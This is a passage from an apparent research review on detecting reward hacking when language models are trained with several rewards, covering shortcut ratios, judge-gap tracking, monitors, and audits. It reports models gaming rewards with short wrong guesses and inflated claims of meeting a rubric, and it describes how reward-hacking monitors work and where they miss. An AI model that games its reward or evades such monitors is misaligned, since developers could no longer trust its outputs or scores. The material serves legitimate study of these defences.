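The rules that rely most on the primary reward protect best against a faulty auxiliary reward, but least when the primary reward is wrong. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer, and a second, independent reward for sound reasoning gives it 0. Gating at $\lambda = 1$ still gives the answer half the full reward, while the product gives it nothing. In a group where every other response fails the checker, gating would reinforce the mistake as strongly as GRPO can reinforce any single response, and the product would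 leave the model unchanged. The product protects against this only if the second reward reliably catches the checker's mistakes, and it withholds credit from any correct answer that the second reward wrongly rejects.

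## How can one tell whether a defence has worked?

A summary score, such as the average of the rewards or the number of responses that earn all of them, can rise while the model gets worse at its task. To detect this, a developer has to track each reward separately, along with response length and the combinations of rewards that responses earn. A comparison run trained on correctness alone shows how much the other rewards reduce correctness. If any rewards are learned, an outside judge also has to evaluate the responses, and some of the main experiments lacked one.

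### When the average rises and accuracy falls

For their mathematics runs, Yuan and colleagues report an overall score that is the unweighted average of accuracy, format and length. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, including those for AMRP, a method that shifts weight towards lagging rewards during training.

| Weights | Accuracy | Average of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 46.0 |
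| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights raised the average by 29.4 points even though accuracy fell by 18.4, because format rose by 68.8 and length by 37.8. AMRP was the only method that improved accuracy, but its model had the lowest average of the four trained models.

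Whether equal weights made the model worse overall depends on how much accuracy matters. Suppose the average gave more weight to accuracy and split the rest evenly between format and length. The untrained model would beat the one trained with equal weights only if accuracy had more than 74% of the weight, and AMRP would come first only above 73%. A developer should therefore decide how much each property matters before looking at the results.

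Accuracy alone can also mislead. When Yuan and colleagues used PPO with the DRBO rule that favours low scores, accuracy was 55.7%, the second best of their four PPO runs. But only 2.4% of responses had the right format, down from 25.6% before training.

### When more responses earn both rewards

Counting the responses that are both correct and short seems safer than averaging, because a short wrong answer no longer counts. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment with the 1.7B model, this share was 4.3% after training on correctness alone and 11.9% after training on the plain sum. By this measure, the sum nearly tripled the number of good responses. The reported rates also give the shares of the other three reward profiles:

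| Training | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 91.4% |
| Correctness only | 4.3% | 26.7% | 7.1% | 61.9% |
| Plain sum | 11.9% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Gating (TAG) | 16.4% | 11.8% | 38.6% | 33.2% |

After training on the plain sum, the model stopped producing long solutions, even correct ones, so every lucky guess was short and counted as a joint success. A better measure is the share of short responses that are correct, which was 38% after training on correctness alone, 30% with gating and 12% with the plain sum.

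The joint rate was also a poor guide in programming. When the 4B model was trained with the speed reward, 20.1% of its programs were both correct and faster than a human-written solution with the plain sum, 20.8% with MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, and 21.5% with gating. These joint rates are nearly equal, but pass@4 was 0.350 with the plain sum, 0.372 with MO-GRPO and 0.595 with gating. Training on correctness alone gave a joint rate of 16.4%, so a developer with no use for slow programs might still prefer the plain sum.

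### What to measure

Five measurements would have helped in the two main examples, though not equally.

| Measurement | Mathematics, equal weights | Brevity, plain sum, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One curve per reward | Accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0% in five steps while format and length rose | Brevity reached 100% while accuracy ended at 11.9% |
| Share of each reward profile | Wrong answers with good format and length became dominant | 88.1% of responses were short and wrong |
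| Response length | Fell sharply | Nine tokens, against 328 with correctness only |
| Separate evaluator | Little to add, because the answers were known | Little to add, for the same reason |
| Correctness-only run | Missing, but accuracy fell below the untrained model's | 31.0% accuracy, against 11.9% with the sum |

Yuan and colleagues track one profile in particular. Their shortcut ratio is the share of $M$ sampled responses that earn the format and length rewards but not the one for accuracy:

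$$SR = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big[(r_{\text{acc}}, r_{\text{fmt}}, r_{\text{len}})^{(m)} = (0, 1, 1)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if response $m$ has this profile and 0 otherwise.

The shortcut ratio can reveal a problem before it is clear from separate reward curves. At step 35 of the diagnostic run, accuracy averaged 0.258, and format and length together averaged 1.187 out of 2. If we treat the length reward as all or nothing, these averages are consistent with any shortcut ratio from 0 to 59%. By step 40, the averages imply a ratio of at least 79%, but the damage had already occurred. Logging the ratio takes almost no extra computation, because the training program has already calculated every reward.

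A rising shortcut ratio does not prove harm, though. Under gating, short wrong answers also became common in the 1.7B model, with little loss of accuracy. The developer also has to know which profile to watch. Three binary rewards have eight possible profiles, but ten have 1,024. Continuous scores need thresholds before anyone can count profiles.

Response length is most useful when accuracy is low to begin with. On the hard problems, training on the plain sum of the rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by only about three points, but its median response was eight tokens long, so the model had stopped solving problems. Length would not reveal a model that reasons normally and then puts a minus sign in front of its answer, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed with their flawed checker.

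Changes in response length can also make accuracy misleading. Early in Li and colleagues' 30B brevity run, accuracy rose as responses became shorter, but only because fewer hit the token limit. Recording the share of truncated responses would distinguish this effect from better reasoning.

Comparing pass@4 with single-response accuracy is another way to check for guessing. After correctness-only training, the 1.7B model solved 31.0% of problems with one response and 48.1% with at least one of four. After training on the plain sum, the figures were 11.9% and 13.8%. If each attempt had an independent 11.9% chance of success on every problem, four attempts would solve about 40%. Differences in problem difficulty explain some of the shortfall, but the model was probably also repeating the same guess.

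### Why the untrained model is not enough for comparison

Training on the plain sum raised the 1.7B model's single-response accuracy from 6.8% to 11.9%. This is a modest improvement over the untrained model, but the same model reached 31.0% when trained on correctness alone, with the same data and number of updates.

In that run, Li and colleagues' strong KL penalty prevented hacking by preventing learning. The 1.7B model's accuracy was 7.3%, and 2.5% of its responses were short, both almost the same as before training.

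An experiment by Ichihara and colleagues leaves the same doubt about MO-GRPO. They trained models to follow instructions using a learned reward that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for matching the length of a reference answer. With MO-GRPO, Qwen's score on the learned reward went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its score on the length reward from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues count this as success because they consider staying close to the original model the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a method that did nothing would also have met that standard.

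### Who judges the result

In Yuan and colleagues' conversation experiment, the reward model ArmoRM both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained models on new prompts. Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 57.9 to about 79 with either equal weights or AMRP. Testing on new prompts can show whether the model learned something general, but that could be a way to exploit ArmoRM. If ArmoRM overrates a certain style, that style could partly explain both the gain of about 21 points and AMRP's small lead over equal weights.

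In their translation experiments, Ichihara and colleagues treated the judgements of GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, as their main result. This mattered because a fall in one reward did not always mean a worse translation. Under GRPO, the BLEURT score in Japanese fell by similar amounts for Sarashina and Llama, but the judge usually preferred Sarashina after training and Llama before it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human evaluation.

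A preference judge doesn't explain what went wrong, so they also ran a language detector on Llama's Chinese translations. Before training, 14.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. They then repaired the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language:

| Training | Win rate, original reward | Win rate, repaired reward |
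|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The repair reduced MO-GRPO's lead from 38.5 points to 2.5. Most of its advantage in this test therefore came from limiting the damage of one fault that a simple patch could remove. A developer who compares a new defence only with an unrepaired baseline may overestimate how much it will help elsewhere.

The early ensemble studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge. This takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training, so researchers can see when quality peaks, but the larger model can share errors with the smaller ones. Li and colleagues checked answers exactly on held-out problems, which avoids that risk for correctness but accepts lucky guesses. To judge speed, they compared each program with a human-written solution instead of reusing the 60-millisecond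 threshold from training, which made the test harder to pass by exploiting the training reward.

### How many runs?

Yuan and colleagues' main results come from single runs with fixed random seeds. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. Ichihara and colleagues used five seeds in their simulation but give one figure for each language-model setting. Liu and colleagues' tool-calling results are an exception, as they are averaged over five runs.

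Li and colleagues also give one result per setting, but their log-sigmoid runs serve as repeats of the plain-sum runs, because the two rules give the same advantages when rewards are binary. On the two smaller Qwen models, the paired runs' final accuracies differed by at most 0.7 percentage points in all four mathematics settings. On Llama-3.1-8B with the brevity reward, the pair ended more than 25 points apart. Li and colleagues estimate about two points of noise in held-out scores, which does not cover this kind of variation. The collapse on the Qwen models therefore looks repeatable, but a single Llama run is weak evidence about which rule is better.

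### Auditing during training

Developers can also look for hacking during a training run. Yang and colleagues score the same responses with their training judge and their stronger judge, then track the gap between the two scores and the fraction of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. They also track the full training reward to check that a defence isn't merely slowing learning.

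A simple model of judge error shows what the gap can reveal. Wang, Hao and colleagues write a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. Subtracting one judge's score from another's on the same response removes the true reward:

$$J_1 - J_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the judges' biases, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are their noise. A constant bias shifts the gap but cannot make it grow, so Yang and colleagues look for curves that move apart. A bias that both judges share cancels out. For example, if both overrate long answers equally, the gap stays the same however long the answers become.

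The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues use gives credit for a criterion only if all three judges agree that the response meets it. This makes undeserved credit less likely but also denies some deserved credit. If each judge independently missed 5% of the criteria that a response met, the panel would deny credit for 14% of them.

Identical scores for all responses to a prompt are another warning sign. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examines a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied its rubric even when the required explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups. In those groups, the rubric could not affect GRPO's comparisons, so only other terms, such as length penalties, could separate the responses. To find inflated scores, the researchers searched for phrases that claimed correctness and had another model regrade the responses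 containing them. Responses that used different wording kept their original scores.

A monitor can instead look for hacking in each response. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), language models rate responses from 0 to 10, with a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest responses in a validation set. Even at this error rate, most flags can be wrong when hacking is rare. If 10 of 1,000 responses are hacks and the monitor catches eight, it also flags about 50 honest responses, so only about 14% of its flags are correct. The monitor's instructions describe how the evaluator works and list ways to manipulate it. Such a monitor might miss the short wrong guesses that summed rewards cause, because they don't manipulate the evaluator.

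*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The detector also helped suppress hacking outside its training domain. Li and colleagues note that this kind of auditing doesn't identify which reward caused the behaviour.

Audits can also correct the training signal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests this on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, which had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned the reward. Correctness fell under ordinary GRPO, but it reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and used the results to correct the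 updates. It reached 95.2% when they audited a quarter of the accepted responses. The task had a single reward and an exact way to audit it, so it was much easier to audit than helpfulness.

Finding a fault takes fewer audits than correcting it. If 5% of accepted responses are mistakes, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one about 95% of the time. The auditor still has to recognise the mistake, which is hardest for the qualities that developers score with learned rewards.
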